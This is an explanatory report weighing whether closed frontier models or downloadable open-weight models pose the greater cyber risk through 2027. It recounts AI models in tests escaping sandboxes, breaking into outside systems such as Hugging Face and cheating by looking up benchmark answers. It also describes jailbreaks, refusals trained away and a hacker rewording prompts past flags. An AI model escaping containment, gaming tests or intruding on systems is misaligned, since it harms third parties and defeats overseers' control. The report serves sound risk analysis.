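# Whether closed frontier AI models or open-weight models pose the greater near-term cyber risk

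## The question and the terms needed to answer it

AI models can now do much of a hacker's work, including finding software flaws, writing code to exploit them, and moving through a computer network with little human direction. Companies, governments and security researchers disagree about which models put other people's systems in the most danger over the next year or so. Some worry most about the frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable models. Those companies mostly keep their models on their own servers, but the models have broken into outside systems during tests, and customers have misused them. Others worry more about models that anyone can download, because nobody can monitor them or take them back. A third group thinks it matters more whether defenders get good models in time.

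Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes two skills needed to attack software. The first is finding a weakness, such as a line of code that could corrupt the computer's memory. The second is working out an exploit, the exact input that uses the weakness to cause a crash or take control of the machine. A zero-day is a flaw that someone exploits before a fix exists. A fix often appears in public code before users receive it. During this interval, called the patch gap, an attacker can study the fix to locate the flaw while users are still vulnerable. To see whether a model can carry out a long attack with many steps, testers put it in a cyber range, a simulated computer network.

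"Near term" here means until roughly the end of 2027. This report uses that cutoff because of the lag, which is how long the best downloadable models take to equal closed models in tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the lag at four to seven months. If it stays anywhere near that, then well before the end of 2027 people will be able to download a model as good at hacking as the closed models of late 2026.

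### Who holds the weights

A model of this kind is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. To run the model, a computer calculates a reply from the user's text and the weights. Anyone who has the file can run the model or change how it behaves by training it further on a small set of examples, which is known as fine-tuning. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished file costs almost nothing, so the decision to publish it matters a great deal.

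The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights private. The developer or an approved host runs the model, and other people reach it through a chatbot or an interface that lets their own software send it requests. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a closed model without giving them the weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer publishes for anyone to download, run and modify, usually on a site such as Hugging Face. People often call these models "open source", but Bengio and colleagues point out that the developers seldom release the training code or data.

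The models at the centre of the dispute came out within about seven months of 2026. On 7 April Anthropic gave a group of vetted defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that is unusually good at writing exploits. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, also closed, the same month. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights on 16 June, according to CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Moonshot AI, also Chinese, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published its weights on 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro followed on 23 October, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that the weights were available to download.

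### Which safeguards survive publication

A developer that keeps its model's weights private can put several safeguards between the model and an attacker. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter what users type and what the model answers, watch accounts for signs of abuse, and ban offenders. If somebody gets round a filter, the developer can fix it for every user at once, or withdraw the model altogether. It can also choose its customers. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, explain that the company released Mythos Preview only through Project Glasswing, a programme for trusted defenders, to give them a head start.

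A hosted model is still not safe. According to Bengio and colleagues, attackers who try to get past safeguards still succeed at a high rate. A closed model's test score may also considerably overstate what an ordinary customer can get out of it. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two institutes tested the American closed models with system-level safeguards switched off, to measure the most the models could do. The versions on public sale have those safeguards on.

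Publishing the weights removes most of these protections, because filters, monitoring and bans all depend on requests passing through somebody's servers. Training builds refusals into the weights, but AISI notes that people who hold the weights can often undo them easily. CAISI goes further, saying that a user who hosts an open-weight model can get around its safeguards however robust they are. Not every attacker needs the skill to do this, because one person can remove the refusals and share the altered copy. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls open release one-directional, because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Rivalry is unlikely to explain this view, since Z.ai itself wrote the framework with Concordia AI, an AI safety group. Hugging Face can delete a model from its site, which hinders casual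 users but does not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

An open-weight developer has to take its precautions before release. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because, it said, the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). In principle, this is harder to undo than training a model to refuse, because an attacker can remove a refusal more easily than supply missing knowledge. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful examples from the training data can be ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as defences added afterwards. But Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with further training, so the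 cut presumably affected only that further training and left in place whatever K3 had already learned.

Someone who has a large model's weights still needs the hardware to run it. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, and KIberblick gives 217 gigabytes as the minimum for GLM-5.3 and calls the hardware hurdle brutal. Tse and colleagues conclude that, for the largest models, the risk from open release lies mainly with well-resourced attackers. That seems right for now about criminals who would have to buy the machines, but it is less reassuring about those who can rent them.

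### Three routes to an attack

AI can take part in an attack by three routes. They differ in who runs the model and in who is placed to notice.

In a test breach, a developer's own model breaks into a real outside system while the developer is training or testing it, without anyone intending the attack. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) mentions several such incidents, including one in 2026 in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Companies that publish their weights also test their models first, so test breaches can happen to them too. Kimi K3 drew scrutiny in August when it escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Such an escape counts as a test breach only if the model also breaks into somebody's system and the test is the developer's own.

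Hosted misuse is an attack in which a person uses a model that a provider runs. The provider can log the use and stop it, whether or not it does. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), testimony to the US Congress, describes state-linked groups and fairly unskilled criminals who had used frontier models in this way. It also mentions malware that called on general-purpose models to write its malicious functions as it ran. When such a call goes to a provider's servers, the provider can refuse it, even though no human attacker is typing.

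Self-run misuse is an attack in which a person runs downloaded weights on hardware that no model provider monitors, such as the attacker's own computer or a rented machine in a data centre. The developer cannot see what happens, and Tse and colleagues add that the developer cannot trace a given attack back to its source. This creates a visibility bias in the evidence, because a count of attacks based on providers' logs will include hosted misuse but omit self-run misuse, however common it may be.

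Open-weight models complicate the scheme, because people can also use them through a hosted service. The programmer Simon Willison used Kimi K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's own interface on the day it appeared, before the weights were out (*Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). An attack made that way would be hosted misuse, since Moonshot could have seen it. The same model can therefore have quite different protections depending on where it runs. For GLM-5.3, *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Of these, only the training carries over when someone downloads the weights. A ban is also less effective than it is for a closed model, because the banned user can download the weights or try another host. Moving to another model after losing access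 to the first is called substitution, and how many attackers do it matters a lot.

Closed models can also contribute to the misuse of models that people run themselves. Thieves might steal the weights, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025. A rival can also train a "student" model on a closed model's answers, a technique called distillation. Meserole warns that this passes on the abilities without the safeguards, and that criminals can then use the student freely if its makers publish it. He directs the Frontier Model Forum, which represents Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other large developers, and these companies have a commercial reason to dislike distillation. The mechanism is still real, so some of the harm done with downloaded models may be partly due to closed ones.

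### What "greater risk" can mean

People who ask which kind of model poses the greater risk may have any of four things in mind.

A greater cyber risk may mean more attacks. This is the main concern of the security writer Bruce Schneier, who argues in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* that AI separates the ability to hack from the skill that hacking used to require, so many more people can try it. A greater risk may instead mean worse attacks, such as ones that get into well-defended targets or do more damage once inside. Many clumsy break-ins at small firms could sharply raise the number of attacks without making the worst single attack any worse.

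A third meaning is marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what attackers could already do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) applied this test to downloadable models and found the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software flaws. That finding covered one kind of attack and the models available at the time, and the abilities now in dispute are much newer. The concept is still useful because it keeps us from blaming a new model for harm that older tools already made possible. However, Bengio and colleagues point out that a series of releases can each add an acceptable amount of risk and together add up to a large increase.

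"Greater risk" may also mean risk that is harder to stop. A developer can quickly shut down a dangerous hosted model, but once a model's weights are published, defenders can only repair their systems and try to catch the attackers.

The answer can differ among these four. Suppose most AI-assisted attacks this year go through hosted closed models because those are good and convenient. Closed models would then account for more attacks. Downloaded models could still be harder to stop, and a newly published model might add a lot of risk or very little, depending on whether the people who want it already have something as good.

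A simple piece of accounting helps to keep these apart:

*expected harm by a route = actors × attempts per actor × success rate × harm per success × share of attempts that no provider stops*

The first four factors come from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which uses them to estimate yearly economic damage. This report adds the fifth because the routes differ most plainly in what a provider can stop. "Success rate" must then mean success among the attempts that no provider stops, to avoid counting the same failure twice. For self-run misuse, the fifth factor is 1 by definition. For a test breach, the "actors" are developers running tests, and the developer is also the provider that might step in.

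"More attacks" means that the first two factors rise, and "worse attacks" means that the next two rise. "Harder to stop" means that the fifth factor is close to 1 and there is no prospect of lowering it later. Marginal risk is the difference between the total with the model in the world and the total without it.

The figures below are invented and show only how the factors interact. Each attacker makes ten attempts a year, one attempt in twenty succeeds if no provider stops it, and each success costs the victim $100,000.

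| Situation | Route | Actors | Share not stopped | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before | Hosted misuse | 1,000 | 20% | $10.0 million |
| Before | Self-run misuse | 100 | 100% | $5.0 million |
| After stricter monitoring | Hosted misuse | 850 | 5% | $2.1 million |
| After stricter monitoring | Self-run misuse | 250 | 100% | $12.5 million |

At first, misuse of the hosted service does twice as much harm as misuse of downloaded models, even though the provider stops four attempts in five. Then the provider tightens its monitoring, and 150 of its thousand malicious customers switch to downloaded models. Harm through the hosted service falls by almost four-fifths, but total harm falls only from $15.0 million to $14.6 million. Without switching, it would have halved to $7.5 million. Total harm therefore depends heavily on how many customers switch, which providers are badly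 placed to observe.

Real estimates are much harder to get. Multiplying averages can mislead, since the attackers who try most often may not be the ones who do the most damage, so Murray and colleagues built nine separate models for different kinds of attack. They advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. When they asked nine security experts to estimate how much AI helps in one scenario, the answers varied far more for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than for the chances of success. Some of that difference is arithmetic, because a probability cannot go above 1 and a count has no such limit. But the disagreement is still a problem, because the number of people on each route is one of the things we would most need to know to compare them.

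## The case that frontier developers are the main source of AI-enabled attacks

Nobody has a good count of the attackers on each route. People who see the frontier developers as the main near-term source of AI-enabled attacks therefore argue mostly from what those companies have and how they use it. In steps, the argument goes like this:

1. The strongest hacking ability sits with a few companies.
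2. Those companies run their strongest models internally with safeguards reduced.
3. The most advanced AI intrusions on record came from those companies' own models or through their services.
4. Hackers elsewhere have weaker models, less computing power and less skill.
5. So, in the near term, the risk of AI-enabled attacks lies mainly with those companies.

No single author makes the whole argument. It is reconstructed from the claims of several people, some of whom also warn about open-weight models.

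### Lambert's essay

In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026), Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who favours open models, comes closest to stating that frontier developers are the main source of AI-enabled attacks. He published the essay on 10 September, after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and set off a public argument about whether AI might wipe out humanity. Lambert thinks extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, but he takes smaller disasters seriously, including cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. He wrote that the biggest short-term risk "could be from the AI labs not taking safety ...", because they had not hardened their own infrastructure, which allows misuse of AI to spread.

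A reader of the essay who works in cybersecurity listed some of the basics of hardening, or making a system difficult to break into or out of, that were missing in the recent incidents. According to this reader, the companies had not divided their networks, so an intruder in one part could reach the rest. They had also given the models more permissions than the work needed, and they had no kill switch.

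Lambert wrote "could", and his complaint is about negligence more than about who carries out attacks. A careless developer can cause an attack by letting its own model get out of a test, or by letting outsiders get in and use or copy the model. There is some evidence of weak defences against outsiders. Fortune (2026) reported that a group on the chat service Discord had gained unauthorised access to Mythos, and that one member had a link to a vendor of Anthropic's. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) describes how a security startup, Hacktron, broke into OpenAI in July by taking over two employees' accounts. Neither case shows that anyone went on to attack a third party.

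The newsletter essay *Look at Them, Dancing* (2026) suggests that frontier developers may simply be bad at cybersecurity. It calls this a comforting thought, because security specialists could teach the developers to secure their sandboxes, the walled-off environments where they test models.

### How well the steps hold up

The strongest models seem to be inside a few companies. Parekh (2026), in *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It*, relays a report by the news site Axios, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer think it safe to release their most capable internal models. That worry is about safety in general, and a model too dangerous to release is not necessarily the best at hacking. The break-in at Hugging Face is more direct evidence. Helen Toner, who runs a security research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit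 on OpenAI's board, points out in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026) that one of the two OpenAI models involved was more advanced than any the company had released.

The companies' lead is short, however. In April, Anthropic presented Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. By September, Fasano and colleagues had reported strong ability of the same kind in GLM-5.3, which anyone could download. A few companies still have the best models, but they no longer have the only ones that can write a working exploit unaided. How much this matters depends on how much more damage the newest models could do than models from five months earlier, which rankings of ability don't measure.

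Much of the evidence that safeguards were reduced comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI said its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Anthropic said its Claude models were running without the public versions' monitoring and filters when they hacked three companies. Developers switch safeguards off in such tests because a refusal does not show whether the model could have done the task.

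Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, made a broader claim in September. He told reporters that models inside the companies have not necessarily gone through much safety testing, and that the companies have not put internal safeguards in place. He called this "potentially a factor" in some of the recent incidents but did not name any. The companies' admissions cover tests, and there is much less evidence about everyday internal work, such as using a new model to write code.

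A model with its safeguards switched off still needs a way out of the test environment. In *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (Axios, 2026), several security experts attributed the incidents to preventable weaknesses in the test environments. In Anthropic's case, a misunderstanding with an outside evaluator had left the models connected to the internet. If the experts are right, ordinary engineering could remove much of this risk fairly quickly.

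Toner is less hopeful. She writes that AI developers had long expected such an incident and that the best scientists and engineers still do not know how to prevent one. Part of the disagreement may be over whether the aim is to stop models from cheating or to stop them from reaching the internet. Nobody knows how to train a capable model that reliably won't cheat on a hard task, whereas people do know how to cut a computer off from the internet. But OpenAI's agent, a model set up to act on a computer by itself, escaped its sandbox by finding a zero-day in it. A sandbox that would contain an ordinary program may not contain a model that is good at finding vulnerabilities, and ordinary sandboxes offer less protection as models improve.

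The claim that frontier developers have been the main source of AI-enabled attacks rests on two kinds of incident: test breaches and misuse of hosted models. The main example of a test breach is the Hugging Face incident, which Toner describes as the first cyberattack that AI conceived, designed and executed. Andrew Ng's *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026) cites the same incident to criticize frontier developers that present their own models as safe and open ones as dangerous. Ng teaches AI online and campaigns for open models. On misuse of hosted models, the security newsletter Risky Business reported in June that a lone hacker had used Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies in partly automated attacks. In *Lessons from the hacks* (2026), Lambert says only that closed models have "arguably" caused more harm so far.

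The most advanced attacks are also not necessarily the most harmful. In the test breaches, the models acted to raise their scores, not to make money, and *Look at Them, Dancing* treats the incidents as contained and low in impact. Visibility bias further complicates the comparison, and the record of test breaches is probably incomplete too. Toner notes that the public learned of the Hugging Face attack only through voluntary disclosures, and Lambert thinks companies have probably missed other incidents or kept them quiet. Nobody knows which kind of attack is more undercounted.

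The evidence that outside hackers are worse equipped is already dated. Risky Business judged in June that attackers could not get an open-weight model to run a whole campaign by itself, although experts were already working faster with one. In July, Frank Teruel, an executive at the security company Arkose Labs, predicted in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) that hackers would spend the next few months making their existing operations cheaper and faster rather than trying new techniques. Both assessments came before the release of GLM-5.3. Teruel also warned that nobody can ever add filters to open-weight models that people have already downloaded, so his comments give little support to the conclusion that the developers are the main problem.

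Outsiders have less computing power, though the gap matters more for some attacks than others. Parekh compares a 36-hour research run inside a frontier developer with 36 hours of use on a $200-a-month subscription. The developer's run uses 31 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, while the subscription allows about 3 million. But Parekh prices the larger run at about $1,250, which many criminals could afford. Lack of computing power is a more serious obstacle to running many agents for days or training a malicious model. Lambert thinks bad actors would struggle to get enough for that training.

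The argument that outsiders pose little threat is weakest where it relies on their lack of skill. If Schneier is right that AI can substitute for skill, users' inexperience will limit them less as models improve. The best attackers are already skilled, and Joshua Saxe writes in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that a skilled team with money can already get into any organisation it wants by traditional means. He adds that attackers can make an open-weight model more useful to them than a closed one by removing its refusals and training it further for hacking.

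### What "few and overseen" can and cannot show

Supporters of closed models often add that frontier developers are few and can be overseen. An anonymous forum commenter, adahn, argues that a company running a model for its customers can watch for abuse, and that regulators have only a handful of big firms to supervise. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026), the computer scientist Yoav Artzi also thinks regulation is easier with a stable group of large companies, and he sees value in having a liable party to turn to when a model hacks into someone's system.

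Adahn and Artzi describe where someone could see an attack, stop it, or hold a company accountable for it. People also use this potential for oversight to predict how many attacks there will be. Saxe expects attackers not to rely heavily on closed models, because dedicated teams will monitor and block them there. If he is right, oversight is a reason to expect fewer attacks from the frontier developers' services, which counts against calling those companies the main source.

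In the previous section's accounting, a stronger model raises an attack's success rate and perhaps the harm per success, but provider oversight lowers the share of attempts that go unstopped and may also deter some attackers from trying. Suppose an attack with a hosted closed model succeeds twice as often as one with a downloaded model when the provider doesn't intervene, and each success does the same damage. If the provider stops four in five hosted attempts, the average hosted attempt does 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 times as much harm as the average attempt with a downloaded model. Hosted misuse then causes more total harm only if attackers make more than two and a half times as many hosted attempts as attempts with downloaded models.

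These figures are invented, and different ones would give a different threshold. But the ratio of hosted to self-run attempts has to come from evidence about attacks, not from evidence about who has the best model or who would be easiest to monitor. Even if the frontier developers are few, overseen, and have by far the most capable models, it does not follow that they are the main source of AI-enabled attacks.

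Breaches during testing need separate treatment because deterrence doesn't work on a model under test, which has no account to lose and cannot switch to another provider. Preventing them depends on the developer containing and monitoring the model, and the monitoring has been weaker than the word "overseen" suggests. Gioino reports that OpenAI's monitoring failed to flag what its agents were doing, and according to *Look at Them, Dancing*, the company learned of the attack about a week late, after Hugging Face had already published an account of it. Lambert blames frantic competition for developers' failure to watch their models closely enough. Outside oversight is no better. Toner explains that the White House had begun, in effect, to require safety tests before a wide release, but this doesn't cover what a company does with a model before then. Having only a few companies to watch makes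 oversight easier but doesn't ensure that it happens.

The argument does support the more modest conclusion that there is good reason to watch frontier developers closely, whether or not most attacks come from them. If a few companies hold the most capable models, a mistake at one of them could lead to an unusually capable attack, and changes at those companies could prevent it.

### The reply to Lambert, and his answer

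A reader of Lambert's essay agreed that the developers had been careless but argued that this was a reason to fear open weights. No one who downloads a model is required to contain it or harden the systems it runs on. The reader wrote that if a model in the class of Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest, had open weights, people would run it "with essentially no sandboxing almost immediately".

This reply is strong because it holds the model's ability fixed and changes only who has the model. If well-funded companies with safety teams cannot keep their models inside a test, there is little reason to think that thousands of strangers would do better, and some of those strangers would be attacking on purpose. The test breaches support open weights only if there is some reason to expect the same accident to be rarer or milder when more people could cause it.

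Lambert answered that open-weight models are "effectively non ban-able for bad actors", and very useful for defence where organisations cannot use the strongest closed models. He added that he had never thought the absolute frontier should be open, and conceded that there was a case that opening it was riskier now than before, which was "Not something I love to say". He may well be right about bans, but open-weight models could be impossible to ban and still be the more dangerous kind. Seven weeks later, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stood by his view that people had exaggerated the danger from open weights, but he was nervous about it.

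The reply is weaker against the claim that frontier developers are the main source of attacks today, because the reader was talking about an open model as strong as Astra, and there wasn't one. If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, there will be one during 2027, and the case against frontier developers will weaken within the period it covers.

The two also disagreed about attacks that use existing open models. The reader believed that people were already using these models to hack companies and that only the models' weaker ability was limiting the damage. Lambert replied that "impact matters" and that failed hacking attempts had been plentiful long before this kind of AI. He is right that the number of attempts is a poor measure of harm, but he gives no reason to think the attempts will keep failing as the models improve.

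The need for computing power may delay the reader's scenario somewhat. Another participant in the discussion said OpenAI's case was unusual because the company had a very large amount of computing power busy on tasks that people were not reviewing directly, and few other computing clusters could use that much without somebody asking questions. The participant worried most about a model breaking into a small cloud company and quietly taking a few per cent of its capacity. Lambert thought people would probably notice a model copying itself elsewhere because the models are so large, but he expected this to get harder as efficiency improves, and suggested as a rough figure that model size might halve each year.

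## The case that open-weight models are the greater danger

The reader who answered Lambert gave a short version of an argument that others have made at length. Nobody can recall published weights or monitor their use, so a gang or a government with some money could quietly train a model further for hacking. On this view, an open-weight model can be the most dangerous one available without being the most capable at hacking. It only has to be good enough for the job, because so little prevents people from misusing it.

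The Hugging Face break-in increased concern about open-weight models. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that many people saw the break-in as a preview of worse attacks once downloadable models caught up with the ones OpenAI had been testing.

### What happens to each safeguard

| Safeguard | Does it work on a downloaded copy? | Why |
|---|---|---|
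| Choosing customers | No | Anyone can download the file |
| Filters on requests and answers | Only if the user keeps them | They are separate programs that run beside the model |
| Monitoring and bans | No | Requests never reach the developer |
| Fixing a known way round the refusals | Only in later versions | Existing copies stay as they are |
| Trained refusals | Until someone trains them away | The underlying knowledge is still in the weights |
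| Watermarks in the model's output | Until someone strips them out | The user controls the output |
| Leaving dangerous material out of training | Partly | An attacker has to supply what is missing |
| Holding a model back after a bad test result | Yes | There are no copies yet |

UK AISI says that safeguards people can easily disable still protect against accidents and unsophisticated users. It also values watermarks because they help researchers study how AI-generated content spreads. Mistral, a French developer, has published a filter called Shieldstral that screens text and images against rules written in plain language, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A bank that builds a chatbot on an open-weight model would want such a filter, but an attacker would leave it out.

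Refusals are easy to remove because of how developers add them. A model first learns from a large body of text, some of it about hacking, and the developer then trains it to decline certain requests. The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem* explains that this second step changes the model's behavior without removing its knowledge. A little more training can reverse that step. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* counts thousands of models on Hugging Face whose makers deliberately removed the guardrails.

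Leaving material out of the training data should last longer, but a partial cut may achieve little. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025, it roughly halved the data from several biology collections. The model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model that OpenAI had trained without the cut. Hacking skill may be even harder to remove, because it depends on the same knowledge of code that makes a model useful to programmers.

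### How well refusals work before anyone removes them

Many attackers will never retrain a model, but they may try a jailbreak, which is a prompt worded to get around the model's refusals. In September 2025, the US government agency NIST published test results for three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the most secure of the three answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

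The evaluation covered four American models, including gpt-oss. NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, gives no separate figure for gpt-oss, but TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports a range of 5% to 12% for the American models. If gpt-oss falls within that range, a model whose weights anyone can download resisted jailbreaks about as well as the closed ones. DeepSeek's results would then reflect how it trained its models more than its decision to publish them.

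However, these percentages apply only to an attacker who types prompts and doesn't change the weights. OpenAI researchers had already trained gpt-oss further, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. It then refused almost none of them and was still about as capable as before.

Refusals also depend on how a request is phrased. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 plainly malicious requests, even with a public jailbreak. It never refused the ten tasks that involved building a working exploit but didn't mention a criminal purpose. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 also refused none of the offensive hacking tasks set by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, whereas the closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the test.

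Some closed models are less strict. Another nonprofit, Far.ai, found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Unlike Z.ai, xAI and Google can still fix the problem for every user.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how much harm a capable attacker could do with it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could retrain an existing model but not build a comparable one from scratch. They then retrained gpt-oss as such an attacker might, using OpenAI's best training methods.

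For hacking, they trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a program or file to find hidden text. They tested it on harder, professional-level challenges and on five small cyber ranges. The training slightly improved its results on the professional-level challenges, but the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, one of OpenAI's most capable closed models at the time. In the cyber ranges, all the models, including o3, scored zero unless the testers gave them hints.

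The researchers also estimated that the model would need about 367 tries at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. On a live network, that many failures would probably alert somebody. But an attacker looking for flaws in a copy of public code can fail hundreds of times without anyone noticing.

OpenAI judged the added risk small, a reasonable reading of the results, and released gpt-oss. But while the researchers compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models on biology, they compared it only with o3 on hacking. The study therefore does not show whether gpt-oss was better at hacking than the open-weight models people could already download.

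It also does not settle how much further training could help an attacker now. Most of the failures had little to do with hacking. The model managed its time badly, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches, and practice on capture-the-flag challenges did not fix these problems. Newer open-weight models are much better at long tasks, so training them specifically for hacking might achieve more.

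Open-weight models would probably most help attackers who can afford to adapt a model but not to build one. The most powerful governments depend less on published weights. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, points out that the most dangerous model may be one a state trains in secret and gives only to its army and intelligence services.

### Why "no worse than what exists" is a moving standard

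OpenAI based its decision partly on marginal risk, which is a sensible test for a single release. If an equally capable model is already on Hugging Face, withholding another protects hardly anyone. But each release becomes the baseline for the next, so the small increases in risk that Bengio and colleagues warned about can add up.

If developers accept any model that raises expected harm by no more than 10% over the best one already available, expected harm after *n* releases can reach 1.1ⁿ times its starting level. It can more than double after eight releases, although no single decision looks reckless. Wallace and colleagues recognized this danger in their own method and advised developers to consider the absolute level of risk as well.

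The least cautious developer can also lower the standard for everyone else. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight models, finds no commonly adopted rules for when a developer should publish an advanced model. If one company publishes a much stronger model than any before it, its rivals can then truthfully say that publishing similar models adds nothing new.

Comparing an open-weight model with closed ones loosens the standard for release even faster. The success rate of OpenAI's models on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance*. A developer who promised to publish nothing better than the best closed model could have published a model far better at hacking in November than in August. The comparison also leaves out the monitoring of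 the closed model's use.

### Saxe's emergency

Z.ai published GLM-5.2 about ten months after gpt-oss came out. Within days, Joshua Saxe argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that people were worrying about the wrong model. Anthropic ran Mythos on private servers, where staff looked for misuse around the clock, but nobody would be looking for misuse of GLM-5.2.

Saxe argues that attackers who use hosted models leave a record with the provider, even if they can keep opening fake accounts and talk the model into helping. If the provider later discovers the attack, it can learn the attacker's methods, goals and targets. Saxe thinks this risk helped keep attackers from making full use of AI agents after Anthropic's Opus 4.5 showed in late 2025 that a model could work through long programming tasks by itself. He believes GLM-5.2 is the first open-weight model good enough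 at such tasks to free attackers from that risk. In his view, removing its refusals would be trivial, and it could run on eight of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chips "in a warehouse somewhere".

Attackers without the facilities to run altered models could pay others for access. Saxe expected criminals to start selling this access, just as they already sell malware, stolen passwords and ways into companies' networks. He thought such services would help with fraud against individuals, ransomware against companies and spying by states, because each involves many different tasks and an AI agent can help with most of them.

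Some of Saxe's evidence overstated GLM-5.2's ability. He cited users who found it as good as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, or nearly so. In July, CAISI tested the three models on building exploits, and GLM-5.2 scored 21%, against 41% for GPT-5.5 and 38% for Opus 4.8. But his argument depends on a model being able to keep working through a long attack, not on GLM-5.2 matching the newest closed models. CAISI found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, a later model than the one Saxe used as his threshold.

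Fear of leaving a record may not have held attackers back as much as he supposed. Tom Uren's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) gives more detail about the lone hacker who used two closed models against at least 14 companies. The hacker claimed to be doing authorised security testing. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of the rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he got what he wanted by rewording the request. He was so careless about secrecy that he edited his CV on a server he had hacked. The risk that a provider would read his logs evidently did not deter him, though it may well deter more professional criminals.

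Uren agrees with Saxe that ordinary hacking no longer requires a frontier model, and he calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He also warns against relying too heavily on guardrails, because a model cannot distinguish a criminal from a security tester without more information about the user. If he is right, refusals account for less of the difference between closed and open-weight models than people often assume. The closed provider still has a record of what the user did and can cut the user off.

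A reader of Saxe's essay also objected that malicious users did not seem to have adopted DeepSeek's V4 models as they had Anthropic's coding tool, even though the V4 models were already powerful. The reader guessed that large models were still hard to set up and that criminals did not trust outside hosts, which might monitor them. Saxe predicted the rise of illicit services, which would solve both problems for their customers.

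The police could also target those services. Uren's column describes Operation Endgame, an international campaign that has been shutting down criminal services since 2024. The police disrupted a malware service called Bumblebee that May, and it was back by October, although criminals lost time and some of their trust in one another. An illicit AI host could probably recover faster, since the weights would still be available for download.

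### What closed developers say, and what they sell

Some of the most prominent warnings come from companies that compete with open-weight models. In July 2026 Amodei wrote that these models "do potentially present a higher risk than closed models", because they are hard to guard or monitor and nobody can withdraw them. He ranked this second among his concerns, behind authoritarian governments having the most powerful AI. He also wrote that testing should be used to determine whether open models really add risk, which is a more cautious position than saying they are the greater danger.

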